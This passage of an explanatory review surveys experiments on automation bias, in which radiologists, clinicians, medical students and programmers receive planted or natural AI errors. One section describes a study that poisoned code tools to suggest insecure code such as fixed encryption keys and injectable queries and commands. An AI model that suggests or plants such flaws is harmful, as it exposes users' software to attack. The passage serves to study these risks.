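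Because the study had no unaided reading, it is also uncertain whether experience made radiologists less susceptible to wrong suggestions. Suppose that, working alone, inexperienced radiologists would get 50% of the 12 mammograms right and very experienced ones 75%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's score by about 30 points, and the experienced radiologists would have done better only because they knew more to begin with. If both groups would get 75% right alone, wrong suggestions would have lowered the inexperienced radiologists' score by 55 points and the very experienced ones' by 30. The published scores are consistent with both possibilities. They do show that when the suggestion was wrong, radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average chose the wrong category more than half the time.

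In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They first read the X-rays without AI, as a baseline. In three later sessions, each at least a month after the last, they saw the same X-rays labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI, and the experimenter read each label aloud. A member of the research team had actually chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong (13%). The experimenters excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story.

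| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays labelled "Normal") | False alarms (8 X-rays labelled "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Correct labels improved accuracy in the same sessions. On the wrongly labelled X-rays, accuracy fell by 18 to 35 points, depending on the session and the kind of error. These estimates rest on only 20 readings per session (five radiologists each reading four X-rays), and the 95% confidence interval around the 33% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

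Bernstein and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger, because they planted errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly and so would be less easily swayed on. They may be right, but accuracy also has the most room to fall on such X-rays, because radiologists working alone miss almost none of these cancers.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a newer mammography study with deliberately subtle errors. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan moved 30% of an AI's suggested categories up or down by one step. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, then with both the AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. Without heatmaps, they followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and switched to it in 34% when they had already given an answer. Answering first seems to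 have offered little protection, although the two figures aren't quite comparable, because someone who saw the suggestion first might have chosen the same wrong category without it.

With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17%. But the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the mammograms for the third time. The heatmaps may also have revealed the errors, because they could have conflicted with the altered category if the software drew them from the AI's original judgement. A natural AI error would come with a heatmap that matched it.

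### Mistakes that real systems made

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used errors that a commercial tool from Lunit had actually made. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the tool's prompts. The experimenters had chosen a set that included 14 cancers the tool missed and 14 normal mammograms it wrongly marked, so the tool was wrong on 47% of the set.

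On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader caught ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the tool. The wrong advice appeared to help on the 14 normal mammograms that the tool flagged as cancer, where median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A typical reader correctly cleared three of these alone and five or six with the tool.

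The fixed order of the sessions could explain part of both results. Readers always worked without AI first, and they may have become less willing to recall patients when they read the same mammograms again. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity even if the AI had no influence. A second group that read the set twice without AI would have shown how much readings change on a second pass. The eye tracking is some evidence against this explanation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding that readers' visual search changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

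The choice of cases also matters. Without any help, readers wrongly recalled about 79% of the normal mammograms that the tool got wrong, so specificity had much more room to rise than to fall. False marks might do more harm on ordinary normal mammograms, which readers would usually clear.

The sample was also small. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.004), so it was fairly consistent across the ten readers. But they all read the same 14 normal mammograms, and a few unusual ones could have produced much of the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows one of these mammograms, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and only two did with it.

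That mammogram also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the "wrong" advice may have contained useful information. The tool marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and the three areas it marked here scored 35, 35 and 10. The experimenters counted these marks as a false alarm, but a reader who saw such low scores could reasonably have concluded that the patient was probably healthy.

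The eye-tracking data are less helpful in explaining why readers missed cancers. On the cancers the tool missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced search effort, but a drop of about 6% is small compared with losing almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, which was Alberdi and colleagues' other explanation.

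#### A model that failed on new X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also used natural errors. Their model performed well on its test images but poorly on X-rays from a hospital. It got only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands right, an error rate of 43%. In an online survey, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations. For each, they looked first at the images alone, then at a heatmap, then at the model's diagnosis.

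| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy after the AI's diagnosis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

Both groups ended up more accurate overall, even though the model was wrong nearly half the time. Without help, participants did better on the examinations that the model got wrong than on those it got right. The model's errors therefore fell on relatively easy examinations, where wrong labels could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. By contrast, the AI's errors in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and in *AI Knows Best?* fell on questions that people found hard.

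The losses were not statistically significant. Participants also gave their answers before the AI's diagnosis on single images, but their answers after it on whole examinations, when they had seen every view. The extra views may have improved their final answers, in which case the figures overstate the benefit of correct advice and understate the harm from wrong advice. Viewing conditions were poor, with 43% of participants using a mobile phone, and this may partly explain why qualified radiographers scored only 57% without AI.

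### Whether experience protects people

Less experienced people generally followed wrong advice more often. In Pesapane's study, the two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered suggestions they saw before deciding, and the two most experienced followed 30%, a difference of only seven readings out of 60. Rainey and colleagues found that students reported changing their minds after the AI's diagnosis in 33% of their responses, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

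One reason could be that experienced people already know more of the answers. Rainey's unaided readings allow a rough check. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points from an unaided 59.0, a loss of 16% of the answers they would have got right, and lowered radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 points from 68.6, a loss of 6%. Radiographers had more correct answers to begin with and also seem to have kept a larger share of them, though the figures are too uncertain to be sure.

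Confidence may be part of the explanation. Tschandl and colleagues treated quick answers as confident ones. When the network disagreed with experts, the experts changed 30% of their confident diagnoses and 54% of their less confident ones. The least experienced people tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident. These results come from the first experiment, where the advice was usually good, so changing a diagnosis was often the right decision.

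In one experiment, the most experienced readers showed no sign of being misled by false AI findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect among the very experienced readers. Most of the other studies that compared levels of experience found that the most experienced people followed wrong advice less often but still followed some of it.

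### Missed findings and false alarms

Three of these experiments compared both missed cancers and false alarms with those in an unaided reading. The table gives error rates only for cases where the software was wrong.

| | Cancers missed, without and with AI | False alarms, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers and marked normal cases | 54% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
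| Bernstein and colleagues, result kept on file, no box | 3% → 33% | 51% → 86% |
| Taib and colleagues, medians | 29% → 61% | 79% → 61% |

In all three experiments, readers missed many more cancers when the software failed to flag them. False alarms rose sharply in one experiment and fell in the other two, though the fall in Alberdi's was small and not significant.

The kind of advice may account for the difference. Alberdi's and Taib's readers used tools that marked places on an image, often several at once. Readers can inspect a marked place and decide that it is harmless, but when a mark is missing they have no hint about where to look. Bernstein's radiologists received a verdict on the whole X-ray. Having a place to inspect can't be the whole explanation, though, because drawing a box around the suspicious area reduced the radiologists' false alarms only from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was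 not a significant change.

Concern about blame may have contributed. Bernstein's radiologists raised significantly fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (80.5%) than when they believed it would stay on file (86.0%). A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded "Abnormal" leaves evidence of the mistake, while an unnecessary follow-up scan is easier to defend.

Readers don't always discount false marks. *The message matters*, an article on how CAD software words its recommendations, cites several earlier experiments in which incorrect marks led to more false alarms. It also cites experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software. So the evidence that missing marks cause missed cancers is more consistent than the evidence that false marks are harmless.

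Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missed findings. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, and in the aneurysm experiment false alarms misled inexperienced readers most. Taib's readers had long experience and coped well with false marks, but they missed cancers they had caught without AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good tool might not notice if its performance changed after a software update.

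## Diagnosis and treatment decisions with planted errors

AI advice on a scan is usually a mark or a label, while a language model asked about a patient writes much more, including possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and tests to order next. Researchers can plant errors in any of these. Written cases often lack a single right answer like the one a biopsy provides, so researchers ask experts to grade the doctors' answers or agree on a correct treatment.

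### Flawed ChatGPT answers for trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences altered ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output. For each case, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references.

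The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. Under the rubric in the team's advance plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

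| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages. They also understate the effect of a single error, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. As explained earlier, this kind of comparison measures k(G + L), where k is the share of wrong suggestions. Here k is one half, so a difference of 14 points implies a difference of about 28 points for each flawed case. For the top diagnosis, the implied difference per flawed case is about 37 points. These estimates assume the errors didn't make doctors distrust the sound recommendations in the other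 three cases.

According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. An error can't mislead someone who hasn't read it, so if the doctors who consulted it were similar in both groups, the effect on them was about 28/0.7, or 40 points per flawed case. The 28-point figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to offer the tool, and the 40-point figure to a doctor who always reads its answers.

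The training clearly did not make these doctors immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, since everyone in the trial had received it.

#### Was flawed advice worse than none?

The trial had no group working without AI, so whether flawed advice was worse than none depends on how the physicians would have scored unaided. With flawed advice, they scored about 57%. If they would have scored 65% unaided, the advice lowered their score by about 8 points. If they would have scored only 45%, flawed advice was better than none. The second case is possible because a recommendation with a planted error can still contain a useful list of other diagnoses and sensible tests.

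An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors working without AI. In it, 58 physicians with AI training worked on up to six cases. Those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%. The 73.3% that doctors scored in the later trial with half the advice flawed is well above that 42.6%.

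The two trials are too different to support that conclusion, though. Doctors with ordinary AI help scored 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other, so the cases, the grading or the doctors must have differed considerably.

### A colour-coded warning

The same team designed a further trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether a warning beside the advice protects doctors from its errors. Under the plan, both groups see ChatGPT's recommendations for six written cases, and three of the recommendations are deliberately flawed. One group sees plain text and the other also sees a warning cue, so the difference between the groups measures the cue's effect.

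The cue has two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions. Below that, a colour shows how far to trust the particular recommendation. To choose the colour, the researchers average the confidence ratings that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. The colour is red if the average is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

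A cue like this reminds doctors that AI makes mistakes, but if red appears mostly beside flawed recommendations, doctors can also raise their scores by following the colours, without finding any errors themselves. Better scores would show that the package works, but not that doctors had become better at judging what ChatGPT wrote. Researchers could separate the effect of following the colours from that of better judgement by choosing the colour at random for some cases.

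Planted errors may also make the colours look more reliable than they would be in practice. When researchers insert a mistake into an answer, the three models rate a recommendation that perhaps none of them would have produced. When the error is natural, a model may well be confident in it, because that model or a similar one made it. The signal could then stay orange when doctors most need a warning.

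The cue might also reduce trust in correct advice. Since green requires complete confidence from all three models, many sound recommendations could carry an orange warning. Suppose the cue raises scores by 10 points on flawed cases but lowers them by 5 on sound ones. With half the cases flawed, as in this design, doctors' average score would rise by 2.5 points. If ChatGPT were wrong in only 5% of cases, the same cue would lower their average by about 4 points. An overall improvement in a trial with so many errors is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use unless the researchers also report the sound cases separately.

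### A model that is wrong about one kind of patient

Qazi's team put separate mistakes into separate cases. Real models can also repeatedly make the same mistake about the same kind of patient. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this kind of failure in an experiment published in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each participant read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

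Participants first worked on two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only its predictions.

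| Change from the 73.0% baseline | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Because these figures include a baseline without AI, they show that the bad advice was worse than no advice, which the Pakistani trial could not show. The bad advice did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good, so if the two types of prediction were mixed, the AI would stop helping once about 20% of them were biased. This estimate is rough because the standard model presumably made some mistakes too, and the cases without AI always came first.

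Systematic bias can concentrate harm on one group of patients. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's patients are over 80, and the model misleads clinicians only about them. Clinicians' accuracy would fall 11.3 points for those patients and rise 2.9 points for everyone else, for an average change of almost zero. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, the tool would look useless but harmless, even though the oldest patients were getting much worse diagnoses. Scattered errors at the same rate would produce the same average but spread the harm across all patients.

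A second opinion may also be less useful against a systematic error, because a colleague who uses the same model will see the same mistake. However, a clinician who sees the model diagnose pneumonia in one elderly patient after another may eventually notice the pattern and work out what is wrong. Jabbour's participants had little chance to do this, since they each saw only three biased predictions. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a biased model's predictions, not whether they would recognise the bias over months of use.

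The heatmaps could have revealed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common in older people but doesn't indicate pneumonia. Yet participants with heatmaps did only 2.3 points better on the biased predictions than those without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps might therefore have prevented more than half of the harm or none of it. Jabbour's colleague Jenna Wiens gives an example of how such biases arise: if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at lower risk.

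### Missing and false prescription alerts

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when a drug looks dangerous. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested false and missing alerts on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees.

Each student used simulated software to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one clearly unsafe medicine and at least two safe ones. In three scenarios, the software gave a correct alert about the unsafe medicine. In three others, it gave no alert about the unsafe medicine and a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, the experimenters switched the alerts off, told the students so and advised them to check a drug reference. The experimenters randomly assigned scenarios to conditions, so harder patients can't explain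 the differences between conditions.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

For unsafe medicines, the gain from correct advice (G) was 41 percentage points and the loss from wrong advice (L) was 29. Students working alone caught about half of the unsafe prescriptions, and incorrect alerts made them miss more than half of the ones they would have caught. For safe medicines, G was only 2 points, because students rarely withheld one without a reason, while L was 57 points. The software would reduce the total number of mistakes if it failed in fewer than about a third of scenarios. But missing an unsafe prescription and withholding a safe medicine may not deserve equal weight. A pharmacist rated one of the nine unsafe prescriptions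 as potentially lethal and five as serious, and the harm from withholding a necessary medicine depends on the patient.

The missing alerts may not be the only cause of the omission errors. Whenever the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine, it also raised a false alarm about another one. Students who had just dealt with that alert may have assumed they had found the patient's problem and stopped looking. Scenarios with a missing alert and no false one would show how many omission errors a missing alert causes by itself.

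The false alerts did much more harm here than the false marks did in some of the mammography experiments, where experienced readers often dismissed the marks. One likely reason is inexperience, as most of the students described their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Another is the software's design, which made removing the medicine less effort than giving a reason for overriding the alert. Students could have found that the medicine was safe by opening the drug reference directly from the alert.

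The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check them, and that the reference should prevail if the two disagreed. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios where they were switched on. The high rate of commission errors is consistent with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that instructions don't prevent automation bias. But because every student received the same warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced the number of mistakes.

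Lyell and colleagues also expected busier tasks to make automation bias worse. They interrupted some scenarios with a dose calculation and made others longer, with eight medicines to prescribe instead of three. Neither change significantly affected how often incorrect alerts misled the students. However, students without alerts did about equally well on short and long scenarios, so the longer ones may not have been hard enough to test the idea.

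### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Written cases give every doctor the same facts, so researchers can attribute differences between groups to the advice. But they leave out much of what a doctor normally does before deciding, such as examining the patient, watching a monitor or talking to a nurse. Simulations can restore some of this without endangering a patient.

Nagendran and colleagues ran the drug-dose experiment described earlier in a hospital simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter played the nurse. The 19 intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After each assessment, the nurse asked how much fluid and vasopressor to give over the next hour. The physicians chose doses, saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and then confirmed or changed their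 doses.

The researchers, not a real system, produced the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first patient always came with safe advice so that an early error wouldn't immediately undermine confidence in the system. The unsafe advice appeared at different points for different physicians. Nagendran and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on how readily physicians follow dangerous advice because the unsafe doses were so extreme. A moderately wrong dose might be much harder to reject.

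Physicians rejected unsafe advice significantly more often than safe advice. After seeing the AI's advice, they chose vasopressor doses much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones. Their fluid doses, however, were on average 155 ml an hour from the unsafe recommendations and 171 ml an hour from the safe ones.

Disagreement among the physicians may explain this. Before they saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour, which is more than their final doses differed from either kind of recommendation. Their vasopressor doses differed from the average by only 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out. When experts disagree widely about the right dose, it is harder to tell whether someone followed bad advice or would have chosen a similar dose anyway.

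The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including the patient data that had influenced the advice and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Physicians did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

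This suggests that physicians noticed something was wrong with the dose but did not turn to the explanations to find out what. The explanations would not have helped much, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same ones for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, to avoid changing two things at once. An explanation generated for a dangerous dose might have contained an obvious flaw, as Jabbour's heatmaps did. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of particular explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

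### Sound advice with scrambled reasons

Jabbour's and Nagendran's experiments changed the recommendation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the recommendation and changed only the reasons given for it, so any resulting difference in doctors' decisions must come from the explanation.

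The researchers' AI system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It also lists the factors behind each dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading, and shows how much each one raised or lowered the dose. Eight clinicians, four with no more than three years' experience, chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked first without AI, then with the recommended dose, then with the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those chosen by three specialists.

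| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations raised confidence more clearly than accuracy. Clinicians were significantly more accurate with both the dose and the explanation than without AI, but not significantly more accurate than with the dose alone. The rounds were also fixed, so clinicians may have improved partly because they had seen the patients before.

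In the last round, the researchers replaced the explanations for ten cases with faulty ones. They shuffled the influences of the real factors, so that a factor might appear to push the dose the wrong way or by an absurd amount. Experts then checked that none of the faulty explanations described a rare but plausible patient. The clinicians still saw the AI's actual dose, and nobody told them that the explanations were false.

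The explanations helped less and in some cases did harm, and the less experienced clinicians suffered most. So at least some clinicians seem to have read the reasons instead of treating any explanation as reassurance. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which adding an explanation made advice more persuasive, regardless of the explanation's quality.

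It is less certain that the false reasons led to worse doses. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it could receive a lower score. Losing confidence is a sensible response to an explanation that makes no medical sense. With only ten cases and four clinicians at each level of experience, one or two people could account for much of the difference between junior and senior clinicians. Reporting dose errors separately from confidence ratings would show whether the scrambled reasons could have harmed patients or only made clinicians more cautious.

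## Programmers given flawed code suggestions

A programmer can often run an AI's code within seconds, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether an AI read a scan correctly. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests then check whether the program does what it should. So a programmer can find many errors without spotting them while reading the code.

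But tests reveal only the errors that affect what they check. A function that stores a password unprotected works as well in a demonstration as one that protects it. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues observe in *Insecure by design?* that developers often accept AI code once it compiles and produces the expected result, without considering security. Passing a test may even make such a flaw harder to find, because the code then appears sound. The same programmers might catch nearly every missing bracket but almost no security flaws, so a detection rate for code means little without a description of the errors.

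### Insecure suggestions for professional developers

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with planted flaws that leave a program working normally. The experimenters presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. They recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a tool that generates code from a description in English, ten used one that completes code as they type, and ten had no AI tool. Each group had four security specialists and a similar mix of companies, but the experimenters don't report assigning people at random.

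Each developer had to write three short programs: one to encrypt social security numbers, one to look up students in a database and one to find an internet address by running a system command. Without telling the developers, the experimenters had altered both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks. The flaws were a fixed encryption key, a weak encryption mode, a database query that an attacker could manipulate and a system command that an attacker could add other commands to.

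| Flaw in the finished code | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The figures in brackets show how many developers took the flaw from the tool. The no-tool figures for encryption cover nine developers, because one did not complete that task.

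Nine of the ten developers with the generation tool accepted its unsafe database query. Nine of the ten without a tool also wrote an unsafe query, and the tenth said afterwards that theirs was secure by accident. After a correction for mistakes people make anyway, as with the tutors in *AI Knows Best?*, there is no measurable loss from the wrong advice.

Flawed suggestions could hardly have made results on the database task worse, though, because only 10% of developers wrote a safe query by themselves. A tool that suggested safe queries might have been very useful here, since it could have raised that figure by up to 90 points.

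The system command gives better evidence of harm, with 70% of solutions unsafe in the generation group and 20% in the no-tool group. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. For the weak encryption mode, chance would produce the 69-point gap about 0.5% of the time. Oh and colleagues report that chance would produce differences as large as those among the three groups less than 0.05% of the time, but their test treats all 118 results as independent, although most developers supplied four each.

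#### What the developers without a tool relied on

The developers without an AI tool could still use the web, so the experiment compares a flawed AI tool with web search. Four of them used the same web page for the encryption task, and its example happened to be secure. If that example had been insecure, the AI tool would have looked less harmful. Eight of the developers without the tool wrote a safe system command without considering the risk, because the function they chose is safe by default.

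Many developers with the completion tool also began by searching the web. When they pasted in complete code, the tool made no suggestion, so they never saw the planted flaw. Less exposure to bad advice may therefore explain their lower rates of insecure code more than better judgement does. One developer started with a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's weak mode while trying to fix an unrelated error.

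Three of the ten developers with the generation tool wrote a safe system command, but exit interviews showed that only one of them was deliberately defending against the attack. Reporting that 30% detected the flaw would therefore be misleading. Of the other two, one had not used the tool for that task because she wanted to think of her own solution first, and the other declined its code because he worried that the tool was unreliable and its code might not work. The developer who defended against the attack also secured the database query, but accepted the tool's fixed encryption key after running into errors and running short of time.

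Security specialists did no better overall than the other developers. Most already knew about the kinds of risk in the tasks, but said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. With only four specialists in each group, this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. The result does suggest that people can miss flaws they know about when they aren't looking for them.

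#### The missing group and the older model

Oh and colleagues had no group with an unaltered tool, so they can't separate the effect of the planted flaws from the effect of using an AI tool. Developers with any code generator may skip the documentation and examples that helped the no-tool group. An ordinary tool might also have suggested some of the same flaws. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of 1,689 programs generated with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. A group given error-free AI suggestions would have shown how much harm the planted flaws added.

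The tools also ran on CodeGen 6.1B, a small model by current standards that supplied short pieces of code on request. The model's age matters little for the flaws, which the experimenters chose, but it matters more for how people work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) observes that software teams have moved quickly from code completion to delegating work to AI agents. A developer who receives a finished change has less reason to consult a web page with a secure example, but the agent may test its own work, or a second AI may review it. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

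### An ordinary assistant compared with none

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied the errors an assistant makes on its own. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an unaltered OpenAI assistant and 14 to work without one. Most participants were students. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for the programming tasks, five of which the experimenters analysed.

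People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. For encryption, 21% of their solutions were secure, compared with 43% in the other group. For restricting access to files, the figures were 12% and 29%. The fifth task, a C programming task, gave mixed results. People with the assistant were still more likely to believe that their code was secure.

The evidence is less conclusive than these differences suggest. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the overall effect of the assistant fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Their paper also gives conflicting figures for unsafe database queries. In the text, the figures are 36% of solutions with the assistant and 7% without it, a significant difference, but the results table has 21% for the group without it. The other entries for that group add up to about 79%,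 so 21% is probably correct, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

An earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), people who wrote C code with an assistant produced 10% more security bugs than people without one.

These experiments estimate how a particular assistant affected people's code, which Oh's cannot do because the experimenters chose the flaws. But Perry and colleagues did not control the assistant's suggestions. Participants wrote their own prompts, and some got better code because they wrote better prompts, so the comparison can't show how often a typical participant would catch a given flaw. Its estimate also applies to a model that has since been replaced many times. An estimate of how people respond to a particular flaw may stay accurate for longer, provided their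 habits don't change.

The unaided error rate also differed widely between the two experiments. In Oh's no-tool group, 90% of database queries were unsafe, compared with 21% in Perry's table, where another 28% of solutions did not run, were incomplete or could not be classified. The tasks, programming languages and participants all differed. A loss from wrong advice measured against one baseline would not carry over to the other.

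### Reviewing code with planted defects

In code review, a developer inspects someone else's program for problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 defects in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The defects included duplicated code, inaccurate documentation and logic errors. The experimenters avoided very obvious bugs, such as ones that would crash the program, and supplied tests of basic functions.

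Developers wrote a third of the reviews without AI. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average identified 42% of the planted defects. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted defect. The experimenters wrote these complete reviews and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told the developers that the reviews were automatic.

| Starting point | Planted defects in the final review (median) |
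|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% |
| Complete review | 100% |

The complete reviews served as an error-free AI control, and their correct advice produced a gain of about 50 points. ChatGPT's incomplete reviews produced no gain. If developers had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of the remaining defects, the same share they caught when working alone, they would have found about 71% of all defects.

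Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automatic review discouraged people from searching elsewhere, which would be an omission error like missing an unmarked cancer. In support of this, reviews written without AI covered 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those that began with ChatGPT's review. But ChatGPT may have missed the defects that people also find hardest to spot, in which case 71% was not a realistic target. Comparing how often developers with and without ChatGPT's review found the defects it missed would distinguish between the two explanations.

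The experiment is less informative about false alarms. Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, but the experimenters planted no false issues, so this rate doesn't show whether people could recognise a bad comment. The developers do seem to have checked the comments they were given. Even with a complete review, they saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code.

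#### Changes written by AI agents

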